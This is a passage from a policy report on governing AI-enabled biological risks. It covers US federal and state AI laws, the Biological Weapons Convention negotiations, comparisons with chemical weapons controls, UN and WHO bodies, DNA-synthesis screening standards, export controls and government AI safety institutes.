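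Two proposals would go further by binding the developers of the most powerful models. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that would require them to test for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, would give much of the enforcement to private auditors. The government would decide what safety results developers must achieve and would license the auditors, who would check each developer using technical standards from NIST or CAISI.

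Few government officials know how to test a model for biological misuse. Licensed auditors could provide this expertise, because private firms can hire specialists faster. But an auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by having the government assign auditors and by letting CAISI repeat some of their tests. Auditors would also need the legal power to access unreleased models, which no voluntary agreement can guarantee.

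The Belfer Center's auditors would examine the most powerful, or "frontier", models. If Congress defined these by training compute alone, as the states have done, most biological models would again not be covered. A federal law could instead cover any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous biological tasks. Someone would first have to develop reliable tests, and a small laboratory would need to know before training whether its model was likely to be covered.

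### How outsiders work on Congress

Bills can draw on the recommendations of advisory bodies such as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). Congress created the NSCEB as a temporary commission, and its members include serving senators and representatives as well as experts from industry, universities and government. It published its main report in April 2025. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, trace S. 3741 partly to one of the commission's recommendations.

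Commissioners who sit in Congress can also introduce the bills themselves. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* reports that in September 2026 the commission's chair, Senator Todd Young, and two commissioners in the House helped introduce bills to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data from attack. An outside group that persuades the commission may therefore gain both a recommendation and a sponsor in Congress.

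By August 2026, 26 provisions based fully or partly on the commission's advice had become law, according to NSCEB (2026). Many of them support industry, so the total is not evidence that Congress is equally willing to impose duties. The commission also publishes draft bills that nobody has introduced yet, and its staff have met more than 400 organisations on a tour of the states. A scientist could propose wording on biological models through either the draft bills or the staff meetings.

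Congress puts many of these provisions in bills it has to pass. The annual defence bill is the best known, because it becomes law every year. For 2027, NSCEB highlights provisions on biotechnology prizes, industrial funding and shelf-stable blood, but none on DNA screening. Congress could still add a screening clause to a later defence bill, though supporters would need to show why it belongs there and get the consent of the committees that normally handle the subject.

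A group with a new idea for such a bill should go to the armed services committees in the first months of the year, before they have a draft. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the text that the full House had passed by mid-October with the one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. At that stage, the leaders of the two armed services committees have the most influence over which provisions survive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to them.

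Spending bills offer a smaller opportunity. Committees attach reports to these bills to tell agencies how to use their money, and could easily include a sentence asking NIST to test screening against AI-designed sequences. This language is usually not legally binding, although NSCEB says it has the weight of law. Even so, agencies seldom ignore the committee that sets their budget.

Hearings are more visible than the work of committee staff but usually less decisive. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026), a subcommittee hearing on 16 September, let members question witnesses about both aims. A witness can put a fact on the record and meet the members who care about it. Committee staff have more influence over legislation because they draft the text, negotiate with other offices and advise the chair on which bills deserve a vote. A page that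 corrects the grace-period mistake and combines the two certificates would be more useful to them than another letter of support.

Congress is slow, and Hopkins blames party conflict and disputes between committees for blocking even bipartisan bills. Working through Congress still makes sense for anyone who needs a rule that applies to private companies and will outlast a president.

### What the state laws cover

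States can also bind private companies, and they have moved faster than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

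California requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law works mainly by making developers' promises public and enforceable, because it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

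New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, its thresholds closely match California's, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A company that breaks the law repeatedly faces a penalty of up to $3 million.

As introduced, a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected AI developers from liability for some catastrophic harms if they published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Supporters could argue that the protection rewards openness, but it would also have made it harder for victims to sue, which would have weakened one reason for developers to be careful.

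These thresholds describe companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The largest version of the protein model ESM3 used only roughly a hundredth of the computing power specified in the California law. Even a protein model that used a hundred times more might not be covered, because California also requires a model to be designed for general use, and a start-up or university would rarely have $500 million in revenue.

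Lowering the threshold for all models would be clumsy because it would cover many chatbots that pose no special danger. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *How to prevent AI-enabled bioterrorism* explains that biological tools learn from narrower data and need less computing power to become capable, and it recommends also considering the amount and kind of training data. A state could set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as President Biden's withdrawn order did. It could also exempt tools that do only one harmless job.

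California offers a regular opportunity to make this case. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The legislature would have to pass any change, but a department looking for technical advice is easier to reach than most legislators.

States can also regulate gene synthesis directly. Hopkins lists a 2022 California law on gene synthesis purchases by the state's public universities, and newer bills in California and New York that would require screening more widely. The California bill, AB 1864, resembles S. 3741 but would apply only in California. A buyer could avoid it by ordering from a supplier outside the state, unless the law also covered suppliers that ship into California.

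### Should a federal law override the states?

Pre-emption means a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. Many AI companies want it because a developer releases one model to the whole country and would otherwise have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Differences between states in definitions and reporting deadlines also add legal costs, which small companies can least afford. Supporters also argue that biological weapons are a national security matter, and that federal testers can use classified information that no state has.

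Opponents answer that there is no federal law to replace the state laws. Pre-emption now would remove the only binding American rules that make AI developers address biological risk, on the promise that Congress might act later. States can also try out different rules. The similarity between California's law and New York's suggests that the patchwork of state laws is less of a problem for frontier developers than the companies feared.

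Congress has so far not overridden state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and an attempt to override state laws through that year's defence bill also failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still reported no federal law with broad authority over AI, so the state laws continue to apply unless a court blocks them.

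The argument for a single national rule is stronger for DNA screening than for AI models. Gammack thinks state screening laws would be hard to administer and easy to avoid, and here Congress has a detailed replacement ready. But S. 3741 does not expressly override state law, so suppliers could still face extra duties in California if it passed. They have good reason to ask that the merged bill pre-empt state law, and biosecurity groups could agree to this in return for explicit reporting and record-keeping duties.

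If Congress pre-empts state laws on AI models, a fair exchange would need to include federal duties at least as strong as California's and a category for biological models, which the states have not created. Pre-emption without those duties would reduce chatbot developers' obligations and change little for developers of protein models, who have almost no obligations now.

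## What can the Biological Weapons Convention and UN bodies decide?

International bodies bind governments, which then have to pass laws at home. They rarely give orders directly to companies or laboratories. The central agreement for biology is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in which states renounce biological weapons. It had 189 members by 2025, according to CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's reports from the treaty's meetings in Geneva. It covers more of the world than any EU or US law. But members can add a rule only if none of them objects, and nobody checks whether they follow the existing rules.

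### What the treaty forbids

Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The ban depends on purpose rather than on a list of organisms, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The article applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it also covers weapons made from AI-designed viruses.

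It is less clear how the treaty applies to the AI model itself. A protein model such as ESM3 is neither an agent nor a delivery device, and the treaty does not expressly ban research. A government that trained a model to design a weapon would probably breach the ban on developing weapons, but a company that trained the same model to find drugs would not breach the treaty, even if someone else later misused a copy. The treaty therefore gives little help in deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

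Article IV matters more to AI developers. It requires each state to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent biological weapons work on its territory. A state can prohibit this work fairly simply by making it a crime to build a biological weapon, and a prosecutor can use that law against someone who had help from a chatbot. Prevention takes more. One government could require DNA suppliers to screen their orders and developers to test their models, arguing that it cannot otherwise prevent AI-assisted weapons work as the treaty requires. Another could decide that its criminal code is enough, and no treaty body exists to overrule it. Article IV is most useful to outsiders for arguing to their own government that new safeguards would fulfil a commitment it has already made.

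### Why one government can stop a new rule

Members hold a review conference about every five years. In between, they meet in working groups and at an annual Meeting of States Parties. All these meetings work by consensus, so any government can block a proposal.

The consensus rule has already prevented the treaty from gaining a verification system. In the 1990s members began negotiating a binding protocol for checking compliance, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States indicated that it could not accept anything they might produce. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegates wanted to continue and could have done so without the consensus rule.

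The need for consensus also holds up small decisions. Russia objects to the way observers might take part in the annual meeting, so members have been unable to adopt the meeting's rules of procedure since 2022. Without those rules, they can settle only formalities. In December 2025, 119 delegations came to Geneva for a three-day meeting. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that they failed to agree on a programme of work or on the rules, and adopted their report on the first day. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional programme of work* (2025) had set aside time on the second day for statements from non-governmental organisations. Thirty such organisations and research institutes attended but lost their slot, as did everyone else.

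A lone objector can't get everything it wants, but it can still reject the whole text at the end. The working group that met the week before left out amendments that only one delegation supported, according to CBW Events' *‘Slow, slow, park, park, slow’* (2025).

Verification would be hard even if every government wanted it. The tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and a few stolen cells can multiply into a large stock. Inspectors would have even less chance of seeing the use of AI, because someone can run a small biological model on a computer in any office. They would do better to look at the laboratory work that follows.

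### What the working group has agreed

The 2022 review conference created the working group to strengthen the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists the seven subjects in its mandate, including scientific developments, compliance and verification, and national implementation. Members urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, but the December session closed with about half of the draft agreed. Guthrie blames some of the delay on Iran, which repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation shared its view. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, called an extra session for February 2026.

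The work then sped up. By the end of August, members had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the remaining 6.5% includes some of the oldest disputes in the treaty's history, and every agreement so far is provisional. As CBW Events explained before the February session, no government has to stand by the parts it accepted if the whole report fails.

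The most useful result for AI would be a permanent system of scientific advice, which the treaty has never had. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a small Reporting Committee of experts, acting as individuals rather than delegates, that would work alongside a larger Review Group that reports to the members each year. Temporary groups could study particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious first choice. CBW Events reported that members agreed in February to pay for the committee's experts out of their regular dues, so the advice would not depend on a few rich donors. A United Nations transcript of the August session shows that the draft has the review conference decide whether to renew the mandate, which would make the system's future less secure than its funding.

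The International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies worldwide, wanted the new system to be independent and free to call in extra specialists (*Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025). The draft partly provides for this. Members have not settled what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, which will matter if the experts on AI come from companies that sell it.

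The members have mostly agreed to keep discussing verification. The October 2025 draft proposed another open-ended working group to study inspections, compulsory declarations, ways to investigate suspected violations and whether to create a permanent organisation. It would meet for about 20 days a year and report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, unless members called a special conference sooner. In August 2026 the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally binding". Meyer has suggested that the 2027 conference put some of the working group's decisions into effect immediately, since they might otherwise wait until 2032.

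On national implementation, the same draft would only encourage states to update their laws on materials and technologies that people can use for good or harm. Its main list of measures refers to "emerging and converging technologies" but does not name artificial intelligence. Meyer did mention AI when he opened the August session, citing reports of AI-designed viruses and warning of a gap between what the technology can do and what governments understand about it.

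An unresolved dispute over trade in biological equipment and materials also bears on AI. For decades, importing countries have wanted to challenge refusals to sell to them, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might help a weapons programme. Under Article X of the treaty, members promise the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes. A country whose scientists cannot get access to a restricted protein model could make the same complaint as the importing countries, and any proposal for managed access will need to answer it.

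UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the working group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual meeting from 14 to 16 December is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic but fears that the whole process could collapse if members fail to agree. Guthrie reports that some delegates have begun to wonder about instead using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, and it has no equivalent of Article X to argue about. But it would be a poor base for rules on AI models because it covers the use of weapons, not their development.

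### How a private group's proposals reach the treaty

The most detailed proposals on AI at the December 2025 meetings came from INHR, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva and the United States. Its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 recommendations, which grew out of a dialogue between American, Chinese and other experts. INHR and 13 other organisations endorsed them. Unusually for a document on this subject, it has American, Chinese, Russian and Indian backers, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India.

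The recommendations cover general-purpose and biological models, but only risks of harm on a global scale. Under them, governments should require safety evaluations for the most dangerous abilities and build their own teams of testers. Testers should examine models together with the robots and software connected to them, and use safe substitutes when a real experiment might create something dangerous. Governments should also require screening by DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop DNA synthesizers, name a national contact point for AI and biosecurity, and consider whether to limit open access to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. For many of the measures, states should only "explore" or "consider" them, probably because the wording had to be acceptable to a wide group of endorsers.

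INHR could not formally submit the document as a government could. Non-governmental groups may attend the meetings but take no part in decisions. UNODA posted the recommendations on its website, but they have no official standing. Governments submitted all 44 working papers in the official documents of the December meeting. INHR's recommendations could be included only if a member state attached them to a paper of its own.

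Without a sponsor, an outsider can still talk to diplomats at a side event. At the August 2026 session, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance organised a 45-minute briefing with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to UNODA. The Johns Hopkins Center and the governments of Panama and Peru arranged another on mirror biology, the study of molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. Working with governments is the better model, because a government that has put its name to an event has some reason to raise the subject in the negotiations. Several delegations have only one person available most of the time, so a clear two-page briefing from a biologist may be the only technical advice they get.

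Recommendation 17 has the best prospects. Under it, members would consider a way to give states expert support on the risks from AI and other new technologies. The planned science system would do this, but INHR cannot take credit for the idea because members had already agreed on the principle in 2022. Supporters could now press for a temporary group on AI and offer their 20 points as starting material.

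Most of the other recommendations need national laws. The aim of the screening proposal already has support in the US policy of November 2026 and the EU's proposed Biotech Act, though INHR does not appear to have influenced either. The proposal on open models has made less progress, since few governments have taken a position on it.

If the recommendations enter the negotiations, countries may weaken the wording that supports them, as happened with the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists from 2021. The guidelines came from the same Chinese university and American centre, together with an international network of science academies. China says that an early draft of the working group's report would have endorsed them. By October 2025 the draft only welcomed them. In August 2026 the draft used "acknowledge". China refused to accept anything weaker, Iran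 preferred "take note", and the United States wanted to delete the sentence. None of these versions would have bound anyone. Supporters of the AI recommendations might do better to keep them out of the text and take them to national ministries.

### What the chemical weapons treaty has that biology lacks

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a stronger treaty than the Biological Weapons Convention. It has 193 members and its own agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Companies that make certain chemicals must declare them through their governments, and OPCW inspectors visit their plants. A member can also demand an inspection of another member's site at short notice.

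The OPCW's members meet every year to handle routine business. The agenda for the five-day conference in November 2026 included the next budget and elections to the Executive Council, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. If members cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, they can decide it by a two-thirds majority.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board can set up temporary groups on new subjects and has done so for AI. The group held its third meeting in September 2025 and invited outside speakers (OPCW, 2025). Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, followed in March 2026. During that time, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were still negotiating whether to have a scientific committee.

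BWC members could copy much of this without a new treaty, if they all agreed:

| Feature | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Possible without a new treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | Standing board and temporary groups | None yet, but the draft would create both | Yes, a review conference can decide it |
| Staff | Several hundred | Four, with three more proposed | Yes, through the budget |
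| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if consensus fails | Consensus | In principle, but members would have to agree by consensus to give it up |
| Inspections | Compulsory, on declared and suspected sites | None | Only as voluntary visits |

Inspectors need a legal right to enter a site, which a state grants only by accepting a binding agreement. Members can still learn from voluntary visits, and the October 2025 draft encourages them to hold practice inspections with willing companies and report what they learn. An operator of automated laboratories could volunteer and help work out what inspectors should look for when AI has designed the experiments.

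The comparison has limits. Chemical weapons usually require large amounts of material, and inspectors can measure how much of a chemical enters and leaves a plant. This method doesn't work for an organism that reproduces or for a file of model parameters. A biological OPCW would therefore be much better at advising governments on AI than at finding a hidden model.

### Security Council Resolution 1540

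In 2004, the UN Security Council avoided the slow process of negotiating a treaty by adopting Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes it binding. The resolution requires every UN member, whether or not it has joined the BWC, to outlaw the making or possession of biological weapons by terrorists and other private actors, including attempts, assistance and financing.

The resolution also requires controls on "related materials", which could include AI. The term includes technology that someone could use to design a biological weapon, but only if a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. Most biological AI models are not on any such list. If a government or the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries, listed a model, the resolution would give that government or the group's members a further reason to control exports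 of it.

Enforcement is weak. A committee of all 15 Council members collects national reports and matches countries that need help with those that offer it, but it cannot punish a state for having poor laws. Its mandate runs to November 2032, with a full review due around the end of 2027. Outsiders can use that review to ask the committee to add a question about AI and DNA screening to the standard form it uses to compare national laws. This modest request would require officials in many countries to find an answer. Changing the resolution itself would take nine votes and the consent of all five permanent members.

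### The World Health Organization

Unlike the Security Council, which gives orders, the World Health Organization (WHO) offers advice. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, published in September 2022, explains how governments, funders, universities and journals can weigh the benefits of research against the risks of accidents and misuse. The framework is not binding and was published before ChatGPT was released. Such guidance spreads when others borrow from it. INHR, for example, took its definitions of biosafety and biosecurity from the WHO text. A research funder could likewise use the framework's procedures in a grant condition on biological models, which would bind its grantees. Scientists can offer WHO worked examples on AI through its expert groups or their health ministry.

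Countries can also negotiate binding agreements through WHO, but slowly. Its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the part on sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic data in return for vaccines and medicines. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have not settled that part, and members now aim to finish by May 2027, according to news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. The talks are not about AI, but biological AI models are trained on this kind of genetic data. A duty to share sequences widely could conflict with the American researchers' proposal to keep the most sensitive measurements in controlled archives. Supporters of that proposal should ask for an exception while the text is still being negotiated.

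### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that deal with AI in general. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups, first in Geneva in July 2026 and then in New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and the panel is not allowed to recommend particular policies.

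The Assembly did not list biology among the subjects for the dialogue, though it fits under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The mandate excludes military uses. The panel could therefore examine whether chatbots help a lone attacker, but a government's weapons programme would be outside its scope.

The panel relies on published work, so researchers can influence it by publishing studies it can cite. Repeating the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and more participants would be more useful to the panel than statements. Governments that distrust evidence from American companies may accept the same findings from a UN panel. The practical aim for the dialogue is to get biological models onto the programme in New York.

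### Are these bodies too slow to matter?

Critics have plenty of evidence. Chan and colleagues observe that international committees on the misuse of biotechnology have struggled with poor funding, weak enforcement and the speed of AI. After four years of work, the BWC's members have still not set up a scientific committee. If the next working group reports in 2032, and governments then have to ratify what it proposes, a verification system is unlikely before the mid-2030s. Consensus also gives any member that might want to cheat a say over the checks.

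Defenders reply that only these bodies include nearly every state. A developer can move away from California's AI law, but most of the countries it might move to have joined the BWC. Israel, which has a substantial biotechnology industry, is an exception. The BWC Meeting of States Parties noted in 2025 that Israel had neither signed nor joined the treaty. The treaty also defines the offence, so if one government accused another of using AI to design a weapon, other countries would have a standard for judging the accusation. A law passed by the accuser would not persuade many of them.

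Guthrie gives the treaty much of the credit for the fact that biological weapons did not spread as widely as people feared. He may be right, but this is hard to prove, since many armies found such weapons unreliable anyway. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union, a founding member, from running a huge secret programme for years after joining, but it did leave the Soviet Union with no legal defence once the facts came out.

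On balance the critics are right about technical rules. A body of 189 governments should not try to set a compute threshold or a standard for testing chatbots, because either would be out of date before everyone had agreed on it. The basic prohibition can last longer because it does not depend on which model is newest. Review conferences have often recorded a shared understanding of what an article means, without amending the treaty. The 2027 conference could record, in one sentence, that the duty to prevent biological weapons work under Article IV extends to work done with AI. An outsider who wants this should find a government willing to propose it well before the conference opens.

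## What can standards bodies, export-control groups and AI institutes achieve?

Smaller technical bodies are better than the BWC's large conferences at answering questions such as how short a piece of DNA must be before a supplier can skip checking it. Their answers are voluntary at first, but a law, grant or contract can make them compulsory. Officials often do this because citing an agreed text is easier than writing one.

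### How a technical standard becomes a rule

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental body made up of national standards bodies, one per country. In March 2024 it published ISO 20688-2, a standard for producing synthetic genes (ISO, 2024). According to the law article *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, most of the standard concerns quality, such as purity, but it also includes instructions for producers to screen sequences and customers.

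National standards bodies choose experts, who draft a standard in a working group. To take part, a scientist in Germany would apply to the biotechnology committee of DIN, the German standards body. The German catalogue entry for ISO's standard pairs that committee with the international group on nucleic acids. Countries then vote, and a final draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A single government therefore cannot block it, although it could at a BWC meeting. The last vote on the screening standard took eight weeks, according to the cover of ISO's final draft.

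Some organisations take part without a vote. ISO lists IBBIS, the screening initiative that held the 2025 roundtable in the European Parliament, as a partner of the whole subcommittee, while the European Commission takes part only in a working group. The American standards body runs the secretariat, and NIST contributed to the existing standard, so American practice will probably strongly influence the next one.

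Work on that has barely begun. On 17 June 2026, ISO registered a proposal for a third part of the standard, devoted to screening (ISO, 2026). It would cover RNA, benchtop synthesis machines, the minimum sequence length to screen, orders split among suppliers, and sequences that match no list but have dangerous functions. ISO standards commonly take about three years to develop, so this one may not appear before 2029. NIST has to finish its own screening tests by October 2027, and the ISO committee may well use them.

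The proposed standard would create no legal obligations. It would require producers to screen orders only if they wanted to claim that they met it. A national law could make compliance compulsory. A research funder could also require its grantees to buy from certified suppliers, as the US policy does, and a drug company could put the same condition in its supply contracts. A supplier that wanted those customers would then have to comply, even in a country with no law on screening.

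In *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, the UK government promised to decide within a year whether its voluntary screening guidance should become law. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* explains that, under the guidance, suppliers should have customers update their details every 18 months. A supplier that already meets the ISO standard could ask officials to accept this as proof of compliance, to avoid a separate British audit. But that government has since left office, and its successor may not keep the promise.

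### Who decides which DNA is dangerous

Suppliers also need to know which sequences to stop, and a list of dangerous organisms is not enough to determine this. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) gives the example of short sequences that come only from regulated pathogens but have become ordinary laboratory tools. A supplier may lose customers if it questions orders for these sequences, or be fined if it fills them without question and a regulator later disagrees. Even responsible companies therefore have a reason to oppose enforcement until somebody tells them what to flag.

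Beal and Alexanian lead the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which is trying to do this. About two dozen organisations take part, including all the major developers of screening software. The consortium sorts sequences into harmless, potentially dangerous and disputed. An earlier working group agreed on 76.4% of the sequences it examined, disagreed about 5.1% and thought the rest too poorly studied to classify. Regulators could start by testing companies only on the sequences that experts agree about.

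This is a sensible way to begin enforcement, but it would help least with biological AI. A protein unlike anything in nature would probably count as poorly studied, so a company would face no penalty for shipping its gene. Beal and Alexanian also want industry to lead the work, because security officials find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare it safe. Companies have the opposite incentive, since each sequence listed as harmless saves them money. The proposal relies on officials to review the companies' choices, but few governments employ people who could do this.

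Five synthesis companies founded their own body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), in November 2009. They claimed about 80% of world capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the members still have most of the world's capacity. A company must show that it can screen before it joins, but the IGSC does not require another test afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

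In one outside test, researchers ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza genome in the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite this as evidence that current screening is easy to get past. The test also shows why a promise to follow a protocol is a weak substitute for regular testing.

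The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to help the suppliers that the companies' consortium does not reach. It began as a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and is now a separate organisation in Geneva. It offers free screening software, the Common Mechanism, and free forms for checking customers. It also maps the industry, and has found public evidence of screening at only 69 of the more than 700 suppliers it knows of. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The large companies that do screen produce most of the DNA, but an attacker needs only one careless small supplier.

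IBBIS cannot compel anyone, so its influence depends on others adopting what it writes. It leads a consortium on screening standards, according to *Closing the implementation gap*, and joining that consortium is probably the easiest way for a small company to contribute to standards if its country takes no part in the ISO committee. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, find that recent guidance already agrees on the main steps. Suppliers should verify every customer's identity, and they should also check that the customer is legitimate and has a good use for the order if it contains a sequence of concern. IBBIS staff helped write this paper and the ones led by Beal and Zakaria, so the three are less independent of one another than they look.

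Zakaria and colleagues worry that standards from rich countries will become too demanding. A small supplier in a country without rules may give up if it must first predict what an AI-designed protein does. They would have such companies start with a search for known dangerous sequences and a simple customer check, such as whether the customer has an institutional email address. This leaves AI designs for later, but it is still the better order because basic checks at several hundred more suppliers would probably prevent more harm than refinements at the few dozen that already screen.

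### What export controls can reach

Beal and Alexanian note that export laws in more than 50 countries already make some screening necessary, because a supplier needs a licence to ship certain dangerous sequences abroad. Many of these laws use lists from the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of about 40 countries and the EU. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary trade.

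Members agree by consensus on lists of pathogens, toxins, equipment, software and technical knowledge, and each then writes the lists into its own law. They also promise to consult one another before approving a sale that another member has refused, which makes it harder for a buyer turned down by Germany, for example, to get the same goods from Japan.

The lists already cover some software, including programs that let certain automated DNA synthesisers design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences, but they have no entry for biological AI models. A government could argue that the parameters of a model trained on a listed virus are technology for producing that virus, but the argument would fail for most protein models. A new entry would be clearer and could cover, for example, models trained on detailed measurements of how listed viruses behave.

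Even a well-written entry on the control lists would have the same gap as the American export rules, because the lists exempt software in the public domain. This exemption would reward developers for releasing software openly, which is the kind of release that worries biosecurity experts most. China and Russia are also not members of the group that maintains the lists.

Only members can propose a change. The United Kingdom has already presented papers to the group on AI risks, and said in its July report that it plans further work there on controls for toxins, equipment and technologies. A company or scientist in another country should start with that country's export-licensing office. Officials there know the existing lists well, but may have to learn from developers which customers need a copy of a model and which could manage with remote access.

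### What happens when an AI institute finds a problem

Export officials would need advice on which models are dangerous, and the government AI institutes are the obvious source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best funded. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its government backing at £360 million, while CAISI, its US counterpart, was to receive about $10 million that year. The British figure appears to cover several years, so the annual gap is smaller. In October the British government added another £120 million.

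Money and skilled staff have given AISI unusual access. It was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these institutes in November 2024. China, which has a similar institute, was not among them. The network's first three joint exercises mainly tested how well models work in different languages and how AI agents handle sensitive data, fraud and hacking. None centred on biology. One likely reason is that a good biological test contains security-sensitive information that governments would hesitate to share with nine partners.

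Joint work on biology has been easier between Britain and the United States, which are close allies. In late 2024 their AI institutes tested a version of Claude before its release, partly with questions about laboratory biology. The British institute, AISI, also studies how much models can help with biological work and how well their safeguards hold. It published an annual report in December 2025, and the British government wants the second edition to inform policy on AI and biology. The reports cover the most advanced general-purpose models, so they could miss a specialised protein model like ESM3.

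If AISI found that a new chatbot gave beginners real help in the laboratory, it could not block the release or order a recall. It would tell the developer, which would decide whether to strengthen the safeguards, delay the model or do nothing. The EU's AI Office belongs to the same network as AISI and has legal powers over general-purpose models, so it could act on the British finding if AISI's agreement with the developer allowed AISI to share it.

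The developer's own safety policy might require it to act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have clear internal triggers for stricter safeguards, but each company plans only for itself. If AISI's warning reached only that developer, its competitors would not know to check their own models, and DNA suppliers would not know to check new customers more carefully.

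Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of plans for such situations. AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each state in advance what would make them act and what they would do. The authority could then spot gaps before an emergency. Mengesha acknowledges that companies may resist because a written plan limits their freedom later. He suggests incentives such as lighter regulation for good plans and a deposit that a company would lose if it failed to act. AISI could try a small voluntary version for biology now and include DNA suppliers, which Mengesha does not mention.

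The UK could also give its institute legal powers. The July report promises to look at legislation on the risks of AI in biology "as soon as parliamentary time allows", a phrase British governments use to avoid committing to a date.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK is setting up a separate organisation for biology, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it announced in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the government's description, which the St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced. Hindustan Times says the lab will also ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon, but the government's text mentions prevention only in general terms. The lab will mostly use AI for defence, and it will not make rules for developers.

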